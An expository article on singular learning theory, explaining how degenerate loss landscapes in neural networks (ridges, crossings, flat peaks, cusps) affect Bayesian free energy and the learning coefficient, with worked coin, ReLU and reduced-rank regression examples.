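# Loss-landscape degeneracy and the selection of simple solutions in singular learning theory

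## Likelihood, priors and the isolated peak of classical statistics

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings describe the data equally well. It uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to work out how Bayesian inference distributes probability among those settings. Neural networks are models of this kind. A large network has an enormous number of settings that fit its training examples perfectly but give different outputs on almost all other inputs. The theory bears mainly on which of these settings learning favours, and less on whether that setting is the one the designers wanted. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, that nothing in the theory guarantees that the favoured setting implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut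 that happens to match it on the training data.

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician long at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed the theory from the late 1990s onwards. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved an early version of its central formula, and his book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* followed in 2009. In a review of the book, Loménie suspected that it could matter a great deal, but thought its practical value still unproved and expected the investigation to need "a small, dedicated team worldwide". For years the work was done by Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Then Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer in Melbourne, took up the book while looking for mathematics that could explain deep learning, and in 2022 he and several colleagues argued in print that the theory applies to neural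 networks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, became interested at about the same time. Murfet told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that when one of them first asked whether the theory was useful for alignment, he said no. By mid-2023 he was proposing to use it to track how structure forms inside a network during training. *Patterning* (2026) and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) are part of the research that followed.

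### Likelihood and loss

Someone tosses a coin 100 times and sees 60 heads. A simple model treats the tosses as independent, each with probability w of landing heads. The number w is the model's parameter, and each value of w gives one probability distribution over outcomes. In models with many parameters, w stands for the whole list and d for its length.

The likelihood of w is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data at that value. For this sequence of tosses it is w^60 (1 − w)^40, which is largest at w = 0.6, where it is about 7.5 times as large as at w = 0.5.

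Likelihoods of long data sets are tiny, so statisticians work with logarithms. The loss L(w) is the average negative log-likelihood per observation:

L(w) = −(1/n) × log(likelihood of w)

For the coin this is −0.6 log w − 0.4 log(1 − w), which equals 0.673 nats at w = 0.6 and 0.693 nats at w = 0.5, using natural logarithms. A peak of the likelihood is a minimum of the loss. When the model is a straight line through scattered points with Gaussian noise of known size, the loss is the mean squared error, apart from constants, so fitting by least squares maximises the likelihood.

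The 60 heads were partly luck. To separate the luck from the quality of a parameter, one defines the excess loss K(w): the expected loss at w on fresh data, minus the lowest value the model can reach. If the coin's true probability of heads is w₀, then

K(w) = w₀ log(w₀/w) + (1 − w₀) log((1 − w₀)/(1 − w)),

which is zero at w = w₀ and positive everywhere else. Nobody can compute K without knowing the source of the data. Its shape near zero nevertheless decides how the inference behaves once the data are plentiful.

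The same terms apply to a neural network, which is a function composed of simple layers with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and passes each entry through a fixed nonlinear function. All the weights together make up w. Engineers choose them by gradient descent, which starts somewhere and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. Gradient descent ends at one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian inference gives a distribution over all possible settings. Singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian inference.

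### Evidence and free energy

That distribution starts from a prior φ(w), a weighting of the parameters before anyone has seen the data. For the coin, take the uniform prior, which treats every w between 0 and 1 alike. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result so that it adds up to one gives the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). The rescaling constant has its own importance:

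Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

Z is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is the probability the model gave to the data before any fitting. The free energy is F = −log Z. The name comes from physics, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) sets out the full correspondence, in which nL(w) corresponds to the energy of a state, the posterior to thermal equilibrium and Z to the partition function. When two models have equal prior probability, the one with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability.

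Averaging over the prior puts flexible models at a disadvantage. The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian model choice* explains why with an example in which someone picks at random between a ten-sided die and a million-sided one, rolls it and reports a 5. The probability of rolling a 5 is one in ten with the first die and one in a million with the second, so the ten-sided die is 100,000 times more probable given the roll, even though both were equally likely to be picked.

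The comparison is closer for the coin. With the uniform prior, the integral is exactly 60! × 40!/101!, which gives a free energy of 69.41 nats. A model that fixes w at one half has no adjustable parameters, and its free energy is 100 log 2, or 69.31 nats. The data therefore favor the fixed model by a factor of about 1.1, even though the best setting of the flexible model fits 7.5 times better. The flexible model's prior gives weight to values like 0.1 and 0.9, where the likelihood is almost zero, and this cancels the gain in fit. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the gain in fit is ten times larger, at 20 nats, while the penalty for the adjustable parameter rises only from 2.1 nats to 3.2, so the data favor the flexible model by a factor of about twenty million.

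### The regular case

That slow growth follows a general law for regular models. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter. For this matrix, being positive definite is the same as being invertible.

Fisher information measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameter moves. It is the matrix I(w) of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood of one observation, averaged over data drawn from the distribution at w itself. For the coin the matrix is a single number, 1/(w(1 − w)): 4 for a fair coin, about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. When the model contains the true distribution, at w₀, the excess loss close to w₀ is approximately

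K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀).

An invertible matrix therefore means that the loss rises quadratically in every direction, like the inside of a bowl.

The two conditions can fail separately. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability w², where w ranges from −1 to 1. Then w and −w describe the same coin, but the Fisher information is positive at both when w is nonzero. This failure is mild because it only gives the posterior two separate peaks and shifts the free energy by a constant.

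Under both conditions the evidence integral has a simple approximation, named after Laplace. Let ŵ be the parameter with the highest likelihood. The slope of the loss is zero there, so the first term that matters in an expansion around ŵ is the quadratic one:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ I(ŵ) (w − ŵ)

Multiply by −n and exponentiate, and the posterior becomes a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance I(ŵ)⁻¹/n. For the coin, MIT's *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), a set of course notes, carries out the expansion explicitly. The result is a Gaussian with variance ŵ(1 − ŵ)/n, which for 60 heads in 100 tosses means a posterior centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.049. Parameters far from ŵ contribute almost nothing, because their share shrinks exponentially with n. What remains is the standard Gaussian integral:

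Z ≈ exp(−nL(ŵ)) × φ(ŵ) × (2π/n)^(d/2) × (det I(ŵ))^(−1/2)

The factor that matters is n^(−d/2). In each of the d directions the posterior has a width of order n^(−1/2), so it fills a region whose volume is of order n^(−d/2). Everything else in the formula, apart from the fit itself, stays bounded as the data accumulate. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + a bounded remainder.

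Keeping the remainder, the formula puts the coin's free energy at 69.40 nats, against the exact 69.41.

The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived it for problems such as choosing the degree of a polynomial, where maximum likelihood alone always selects the highest degree available. His proof covered only linear subfamilies of what are now known as exponential families, but within that class, any prior density that is bounded, and bounded away from zero near each point, leads to the same two terms. Because the prior matters so little, the criterion found users well outside Bayesian statistics. An earlier criterion, proposed by Hirotugu Akaike, had a penalty of one nat per parameter regardless of sample size. Schwarz's penalty of ½ log n per parameter is larger from eight observations onwards and keeps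 growing. According to the MIT notes, this growth means that if one of the candidate models is correct, the BIC selects the smallest correct one with a probability that tends to one, while Akaike's criterion retains a fixed chance of selecting a model that is too large.

For a model with 10 parameters and 10,000 observations, the penalty is 5 × log 10,000, or about 46 nats. The posterior is roughly a hundredth as wide as the prior in each of ten directions, so it occupies about 10^(−20) of the prior's volume, which gives the same penalty because −log 10^(−20) is about 46. To beat a model with no adjustable parameters, the 10-parameter model's best setting must make the data about 10^20 times more probable, an average improvement of less than 0.005 nats per observation.

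### When the best parameter is not isolated

The derivation requires a single point to expand around and a bowl-shaped surface near it. A small change to the coin example removes both. Suppose a machine shows heads exactly when two hidden switches both close, which they do independently with unknown probabilities a and b. The probability of heads is then ab. After 60 heads in 100 trials, the pairs (0.6, 1), (0.75, 0.8) and (1, 0.6) all fit equally well, as does every other pair on the curve ab = 0.6. Moving along that curve does not change the probability of heads, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction and the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero. The Laplace formula includes that determinant raised to the power −½, so it gives an infinite value for the evidence.

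The true evidence is finite, and in this case easy to find. If a and b have independent uniform priors, their product p has prior density −log p, which is 0.51 at p = 0.6. With plenty of data, the evidence is therefore about half that of the ordinary one-parameter coin. The second parameter lowers the log evidence by roughly 0.7 nats, and this reduction stays near that value as more trials are added. The BIC penalty for the second parameter is 2.3 nats after 100 trials and 4.6 after 10,000. The BIC penalty is too large because the well-fitting pairs fill a strip of width n^(−1/2) along a curve of fixed length, so their volume shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the formula for two parameters assumes n^(−1).

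Models with such curves are the norm in machine learning. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists neural networks, mixtures of distributions, matrix factorisations and Markov models among them, and concludes that almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe proved that for a broad class of these models, a number now called the learning coefficient replaces the d/2 in the penalty, and that it is never larger than d/2 and often smaller.

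The two-switch model doesn't need a new theory, because replacing a and b with their product makes it regular again. This works because the curve of equally good parameters is smooth and has one idle direction at every point. Neural networks also have settings where, as Filan puts it to Murfet, one can change the parameter in one way or in another but not in both at once. Two curves of equally good parameters cross at such a point, with different idle directions, and no single substitution like p = ab removes both.

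## Ridges, crossings and flat peaks

The excess loss can take several shapes around its lowest point, including a crossing, and two parameters are enough to show the four that matter here. Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers with true means of zero and independent Gaussian noise of variance ½, and a model with parameters a and b predicts the two means. With that variance, the excess loss is exactly the sum of the squared errors in the predicted means. A model that predicts (a, b) therefore has excess loss a² + b². Predicting (a, 0) gives a², which doesn't depend on b. Predicting (ab, 0) gives a²b², and predicting (a², b²) gives a⁴ + b⁴.

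On the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, which has an area of 4, the four losses compare as follows:

| Excess loss | Best parameters | Second derivatives at the origin | Area where the loss is below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | the origin | 2 along a, 2 along b | 0.0003 |
| a² | the line a = 0 | 2 along a, 0 along b | 0.040 |
| a²b² | both axes | all zero | 0.224 |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | the origin | all zero | 0.037 |

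The first shape is an ordinary peak of the likelihood, with the bowl-shaped loss of a regular model. The second is a ridge, a connected curve or surface of equally good parameters, like the curve ab = 0.6 for the two switches. The third, which Levine uses as a first example of a singularity, has two ridges that cross at the origin. The loss stays the same along either axis, but it is 0.0625 higher at (0.5, 0.5).

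The fourth shape, a flat peak, has a single best parameter. Any move away from it raises the loss, but only slightly at first. Moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0001, whereas the same move from the ordinary peak raises it by 0.01. The region within 0.0001 of the best loss is therefore about 120 times as large as the ordinary peak's, and nearly as large as the ridge's. A best parameter is degenerate if the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, in some direction from it, so the flat peak is degenerate too. The learning coefficient, which measures how fast these areas shrink as the tolerance shrinks, is 1 for the ordinary peak and ½ for each of the other three shapes.

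Second derivatives alone can't identify the shape. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero at the origin for both the crossing and the flat peak, and it would also be zero for a loss that didn't depend on a or b. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) add in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the shape can depend on the scale at which one examines the loss. Their example has one parameter and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small. For c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The loss looks like a flat peak well above that level and like an ordinary one well below it, a difference that only a very large data set would reveal.

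### Copies of a solution

Some symmetries of a network produce no degeneracy. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units,

f(x) = q₁σ(w₁x) + q₂σ(w₂x),

where σ is the fixed nonlinear function. Exchanging (w₁, q₁) with (w₂, q₂) gives a different parameter and the same function. If the first parameter was a peak, the second is another just like it, as w and −w were for the coin that lands heads with probability w². A layer of r units has r! such copies of each solution. For ten units that is 3,628,800 copies, which together lower the free energy by log 3,628,800, or about 15 nats, compared with one copy alone.

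In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a network that has just enough units to reach zero loss and whose zero-loss solutions differ only in the order of their units. These copies are isolated points, but adding one unit to each layer connects them all into a single set.

A spare unit can take over from a working one without changing the loss. The spare starts with outgoing weight zero, so its incoming weight can change freely until it matches the working unit's. The two units then compute the same thing, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so the working unit's outgoing weight can shift entirely to the spare. The original unit then has outgoing weight zero and becomes the spare. Repeating this exchange can put the units in any order. With two necessary units and one spare, the solutions form 12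 flat pieces joined to one another, and with three necessary units and one spare, they form 60.

### Where ridges in networks come from

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In the two-weight network f(x) = q ReLU(wx), with w positive, doubling w and halving q therefore leaves the output unchanged for every x. If the true slope for positive inputs is 2, then (w, q) = (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all lie on the ridge wq = 2. Every hidden ReLU unit in a larger network allows the same rescaling, so these networks are never regular.

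If the model stays the same but the true slope is zero, the smooth ridge wq = 2 becomes wq = 0, a pair of crossing lines. On the line q = 0, the hidden unit doesn't affect the output, so w can take any value. On the line w = 0, the unit outputs zero, so q can take any value. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the excess loss is proportional to w²q², the third shape in the table.

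Matrix products also create ridges. Suppose the first layer copies the input x into two hidden units with no nonlinearity, and the units have outgoing weights w₁ and w₂. The output is (w₁ + w₂)x, so w₁ can rise by any amount if w₂ falls by the same amount. The first layer's matrix has rank one, so it passes on only one independent signal, to which the second layer applies two weights. More generally, when one matrix A feeds directly into another matrix B, only the product BA affects the output, so inserting any invertible matrix C and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, contain such a pair. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, each head has as many free directions as the square of its width, or 4,096 for a width of 64.

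This freedom grows when the product has low rank. Two 2-by-2 matrices together have eight entries. If their product must equal a given invertible matrix, the solutions form a smooth four-dimensional surface. If the product must equal zero, the solutions form three surfaces that cross, one of which has five dimensions.

The amount of redundancy can therefore differ between parameter settings of the same network. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) measure it using the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. One of their examples has one input, two hidden units, a ReLU on the output and seven parameters. At one setting, five numbers describe the function: the positions of two bends, two slopes and a height. That leaves a ridge of two dimensions, one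 for rescaling each hidden unit. At another setting, the first hidden unit only lowers the final ReLU's input where its output is already zero. One bend and one slope describe the function there, so the ridge has five dimensions.

Large ridges of this sort are rare in simple networks. *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu) classifies every change of parameters that preserves the function of a fully connected two-layer ReLU network, and finds that only degenerate cases allow anything beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves that, in deeper networks where no layer is narrower than the input, some parameter settings have no other symmetries.

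### Hebbar's argument from lost information

Ridges can also depend on the training data. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), Vivek Hebbar argued that a network has an especially large set of solutions when it discards information that distinguishes its training inputs. Hebbar hoped that the size of these sets would help predict which solution training finds.

Suppose a network with N parameters is trained on k examples, each labelled with a single number. Fitting one example means satisfying one equation, which normally removes one dimension from the set of allowed parameters, so fitting all k leaves N − k dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, made this count rigorous for networks with smooth nonlinear functions and more parameters than examples. After an arbitrarily small change to the labels, if one is needed, the set of parameters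 with zero loss is either empty or a smooth surface of exactly N − k dimensions.

Hebbar's question was when the set can be larger. For each training input, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters, and make these k gradients the columns of a matrix G. Moving along the solution set changes none of the k outputs, so every gradient is perpendicular to the set. The gradients span a space of dimension rank(G), and two perpendicular spaces fit into N dimensions only if their own dimensions add up to at most N. Hence

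dim(solution set) ≤ N − rank(G).

The set can have more than N − k dimensions only if G has rank below k, that is, if the gradients are linearly dependent.

Such dependence is likely when a network discards information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the rest of the computation is the same for both, so their gradients agree in every later weight and can differ only in the earlier ones. If s inputs merge in this way, subtracting one input's gradient from each of the others gives s − 1 differences that involve only the earlier weights. These differences must be linearly dependent if there are fewer than s − 1 earlier weights. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that is off passes no gradient back to the weights that feed it.

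A network with four parameters is enough to see this:

f(x) = q ReLU(wx + b) + c

The network q ReLU(wx + b) + c fits the inputs −2, −1 and 1 with labels 0, 0 and 1 exactly only if its hidden unit is off at −2 and −1 and on at 1. The gradients of the output at these inputs, with parameters in the order w, b, q, c, are then (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (q, q, w + b, 1). The first two are equal because the unit is off at both inputs. The gradients therefore have rank 2, so the bound allows the solution set at most two dimensions. The set is given by c = 0 and q(w + b) = 1 with −w < b < w, and it has two dimensions, one more than N − k.

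This extra dimension is fragile, as Cooper's theorem suggests. If the label at −1 changes from 0 to 0.001, the unit has to be on at −1 to give it a different output from −2. The exact solutions then shrink to a single curve, so their dimension is N − k again. Yet every parameter in the old two-dimensional set still has a total squared error of only 0.000001. The degeneracy is gone in the strict sense, but detecting the change would take a great deal of data.

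The argument assumes that the output is differentiable at the point, which excludes the corners of ReLU functions. The comparison with N − k also requires more parameters than training examples, a condition that many large language models don't meet. The bound is also only an upper limit on the dimension of the solution set. At the origin, the crossing and the flat peak both have zero gradients, so the bound allows two dimensions in each case, but the crossing has dimension one and the flat peak has dimension zero. However, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves that if the rank takes its maximum value at every best parameter, the learning coefficient is half that rank.

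Readers of Hebbar's post raised further objections. One identified the central result as a version of the submersion theorem, a standard fact about smooth functions, and doubted that anything so general could reveal much about neural networks. The same reader questioned the step from outputs to loss, where Hebbar had equated the rank of G with the rank of the Hessian. The two ranks are equal for squared error at zero loss, where the Hessian is 2GGᵀ, but can differ elsewhere. Another reader disliked the phrase "information loss", arguing that if some examples add no new constraint, the data are redundant and nothing has been lost. Hebbar conceded several of these points and later judged the exact claim irrelevant to practical networks, though a version with nearly dependent gradients might be salvageable.

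The early experiments were discouraging as well. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, Hebbar found that the dimension of the solution set poorly predicted which solution training reached. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, the write-up of an eight-day project from 2022, started from the similar idea that a network that stores its training data in fewer weights leaves more weights free, and so should sit in a broader basin. The project trained small networks on XOR, a task with four examples in which the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It ran training 150 times for each network size and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian, a rough measure of the number of free directions. The most common count was slightly below the maximum, and solutions with the maximum became rarer as the networks grew wider.

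One explanation suggested in the project is that symmetries might create many more copies of the slightly smaller basins. A commenter pointed to the sides of the basin, since a ball falls more easily into a wide, sloping hole than into a narrow shaft with a larger floor. The results come from tiny networks on one toy task, but they are enough to refute the simple prediction that training nearly always ends in the solution set with the most dimensions.

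### The same function, or the same answers on the training inputs

In the four-parameter network, one dimension of the solution set leaves the function unchanged and the other changes it. The first is rescaling. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing q by the same number gives the same output for every x. The second moves the bend in the function, at x = −b/w, within the gap between −1 and 1. The bend is at 0 when (w, b, q) = (1, 0, 1) and at ½ when (w, b, q) = (1, −½, 2). Both settings fit the three training examples perfectly, but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 5.

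The functional dimension defined by Grigsby and colleagues makes the distinction exact. Counted over all inputs, it is 3 here, for the bend, the slope and the height. For a finite set of inputs, they define the batch functional dimension, which is the rank of G and equals 2 for the three training inputs. Subtracting each dimension from N gives one direction that preserves the function everywhere and two that preserve the training outputs. The two dimensions are equal when the inputs are varied enough, but this is unlikely when there are few inputs compared with parameters.

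Several of the redundancies that Bushnaq and colleagues describe depend on the training inputs in this way. If one unit's activation is a fixed combination of other units' activations on every training input, many settings of the next layer's weights give the same result on those inputs, which frees one weight for each unit in that layer. If two ReLU units switch on for exactly the same training inputs, they behave like part of a linear layer on the training data, so one can partly mix them and undo the mixing in the next layer. If a new input breaks the pattern, the weights that were free affect the output again.

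Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, to limit the damage by pushing unused weights towards zero. In the four-parameter network, the smallest weights that fit the data put the bend at −1, which makes the output at x = 3 equal to 2. The penalty favours this function over the others that fit, but the three examples provide no evidence that this function is the right one.

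More data from the same source can remove some of this ambiguity, because the excess loss K depends on every input the source can produce. If the source also produces inputs between −1 and 1, or above 1, sliding the bend changes K, and only the rescaling ridge remains. If it produces only −2, −1 and 1, the sliding direction is a ridge of K itself, and more observations will never determine what the network should output at 3.

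## The learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy

The learning coefficient measures how quickly good parameters become rare as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters whose excess loss is at most ε:

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, taken over all w with K(w) ≤ ε

Suppose that K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and that the prior is smooth and positive on a bounded parameter space. Then, as ε goes to zero,

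V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one. Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so near-optimal parameters stay plentiful even under a strict tolerance. In a regular model with d parameters, the region where K is at most ε is a small ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

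*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) expresses the same law in bits. Specifying a region that holds a fraction V of the prior takes −log₂ V bits. Halving a small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying a parameter with half the excess loss takes about λ more bits. For a model with ten parameters, each halving takes five more bits if the model is regular (λ = 5) and two if it is singular with λ = 2.

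### Working out the exponent for four shapes

For a loss with two parameters, a and b, V(ε) is an area. The uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 has density ¼, which affects only the constant c, so we can leave it out and use the plain area.

For the ordinary peak, a² + b², the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1, and each halving of ε requires one more bit. For the ridge, a², the region is a strip of width 2√ε, length 2 and area 4√ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1.

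For the flat peak, a⁴ + b⁴, we can substitute a = ε^(1/4) u and b = ε^(1/4) v. The condition a⁴ + b⁴ ≤ ε then becomes u⁴ + v⁴ ≤ 1, which describes a region of area 3.71 for every ε. Converting back to a and b multiplies the area by ε^(1/4) twice, so V(ε) = 3.71√ε, and again λ = ½ and m = 1. Pepin Lehalleur's lecture slides, *Singular learning theory* (2024), give the general rule that λ = d/N if every term of the loss has degree N and the best parameter is a single point.

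The same change of scale almost works for the crossing, a²b². The condition becomes u²v² ≤ 1, but that region has arms running out along both axes, and their total area is infinite. The edges of the square cut the arms off, and in the rescaled picture those edges move outwards as ε shrinks. Integrating directly over one quadrant, where the condition is ab ≤ √ε, gives

√ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε),

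with the integral running from √ε to 1. The four quadrants together have area 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

Although the extra logarithm grows slowly, the crossing has 5.6 times as much area within tolerance as the single ridge at ε = 0.0001, and almost 15 times as much at ε = 10^(−12). The logarithm also slows the approach to the limit. Halving ε requires 0.41 more bits at 0.0001 and 0.47 more at 10^(−12), still short of the limiting value of λ = 1/2 bit.

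### A ridge with a cusp

At the crossing, the exponent is the same as at other points on the two axes, and only m is larger. At some singular points the exponent itself is smaller. Suppose a model with parameters x and y predicts the value y² − x³ for a quantity whose true mean is zero, so that

K = (y² − x³)².

The best parameters form the curve y² = x³. Its two branches, one above the x-axis and one below, meet at the origin in a sharp point called a cusp. At every other point on the curve, K stays at zero along the curve and rises quadratically away from it, so the exponent is ½.

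At the cusp, substituting x = t²u and y = t³v gives K = t¹²(v² − u³)², and areas in x and y are t² × t³ = t⁵ times those in u and v. Setting t = ε^(1/12) turns the condition K ≤ ε into |v² − u³| ≤ 1. This region also has infinitely long arms, but their width falls off like u^(−3/2), fast enough for the total area to be finite. V(ε) is therefore proportional to t⁵ = ε^(5/12), with no logarithmic factor, so the cusp has λ = 5/12 and m = 1.

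Because 5/12 is less than ½, the neighbourhood of the cusp holds almost all of the near-optimal volume when ε is small enough, although the cusp is a single point on the ridge. The ratio of this volume to the volume along the rest of the ridge grows like ε^(−1/12), which reaches ten only when ε is 10^(−12). The difference in λ is larger when three straight ridges meet at a point. For x²y²(x + y)², Pepin Lehalleur gives λ = 1/3 at the origin and ½ elsewhere on the three lines.

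Comparing points in this way requires a version of λ for each point. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is defined at a local minimum w* of the loss. It is the exponent that describes how the volume of parameters w with K(w) − K(w*) ≤ ε, inside a small ball around w*, scales as ε shrinks. The ball must be small enough that shrinking it further doesn't change the exponent, since a larger ball can give a different one. For example, the point (0.01, 0.001) lies on the curve y² = x³, close to the cusp. A ball of radius 0.02 around it contains the cusp and gives 5/12, while a ball of radius 0.005 gives ½.

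A model's learning coefficient is the smallest local learning coefficient among its best parameters. The local coefficient also applies to a solution that is only locally best, so it suits trained networks, which end up at one particular parameter setting. Lau and colleagues introduced it for that purpose, along with a way to estimate it by sampling parameters near the solution.

### Resolving a singularity

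The cusp calculation worked because a substitution simplified the loss. The simplest form of all is a product of powers. Suppose that in some coordinates u₁, …, u_d the loss is

K = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d),

and that changing to these coordinates multiplies volumes by |u₁^(h₁) × … × u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), leaving out coordinates that don't appear in K, and m is how many coordinates share that smallest value. The crossing a²b² already has this form, with no volume factor. Both coordinates give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

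Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities implies that every analytic loss has substitutions that bring K and the volume factor into this form near each point, up to multipliers that are never zero. Covering all the best parameters may take several overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates, and λ is the smallest value found in any patch. A loss has many resolutions, but they all give the same λ.

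For the ordinary peak, the substitution a = u, b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), with volume factor |u|. It replaces the origin with a line of points, one for each slope v at which a path can approach it. Since 1 + v² is never zero, only u affects λ, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. For the flat peak, the same substitution gives K = u⁴(1 + v⁴), so λ = 2/4 = ½. To the right of the cusp, the substitution x = t², y = t³v gives K = t¹²(v² − 1)², with volume factor 2t⁴. The coordinate t gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12, and the factor (v² − 1)², which is zero along the two branches of the curve, gives ½.

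Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K. Equivalently, λ is the value of s at which the integral of K^(−s) near the best parameters becomes infinite as s increases. For the loss a², the integral of |a|^(−2s) is finite exactly when s is below ½, so λ = ½.

Finding a resolution by hand is hard even for small models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm guaranteed to find the exact local value for any polynomial in two variables. The algorithm plots the exponents of the polynomial's terms as points in the plane. For the cusp, the expansion y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶ gives the points (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0). They lie on a line that meets the diagonal at (12/5, 12/5), and λ is the reciprocal of 12/5, which is 5/12. Some polynomials need a change of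 variables before this method gives the correct λ, and the algorithm finds that change.

They also applied the algorithm to small networks that square their activations and reuse one weight matrix, determined by two parameters, in every layer. When the true function is zero, λ at the point where both parameters are zero falls from 3/4 with one layer to 1/4 with two and 3/124 with five. The parameter count can't explain this decrease, because it is the same at every depth.

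### A linear network with 26 parameters

Researchers have worked out exact learning coefficients for several families of practical models, including mixtures, restricted Boltzmann machines, linear networks of any depth and, in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025), models that explain many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer, is the easiest to follow. A network of this kind with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs has 26 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 13. If the true relationship has rank one, and therefore needs only one hidden unit, the network's local coefficient is 7 at some solutions and 21/2 at others.

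The difference comes from the spare unit. Matching the rank-one relationship fixes 12 combinations of parameters. The loss rises quadratically in each, so each contributes ½, for a total of 6. After a change of coordinates, the spare unit has two incoming weights p and nine outgoing weights q left, which add a term to the loss that behaves like |p|²|q|². The last three parameters change the two matrices without changing their product, so they contribute nothing.

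If q is zero and p is not, the spare unit's signal doesn't reach the outputs. Moving any of its nine outgoing weights raises the loss quadratically, so λ is 6 + 9/2 = 21/2. If p is zero and q is not, the spare unit carries no signal. Of its weights, only the two incoming ones affect the loss, so λ is 6 + 1 = 7. When both are zero, the two families of solutions meet, and λ is again 7. All of these solutions compute the same function. The second family is more degenerate only because the network has fewer inputs than outputs.

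### What flat directions and second derivatives miss

Two shortcuts look as if they should give λ without any algebraic geometry. One counts the directions that leave the ridge and allows ½ for each. The other takes half the rank of the Hessian. They give the following values at the origin:

| Excess loss | λ | m | Half the number of directions off the ridge | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
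| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| a²b² | ½ | 2 | ½ | 0 |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (y² − x³)² | 5/12 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Counting directions can only overestimate λ, because it assumes that the loss rises quadratically off the ridge, while the true rise may be slower. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that half the rank of the Hessian, by contrast, is never more than the local learning coefficient. Near a local minimum where the Hessian has rank r, one can choose coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic terms. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the remainder contributes the rest, which the Hessian does not determine.

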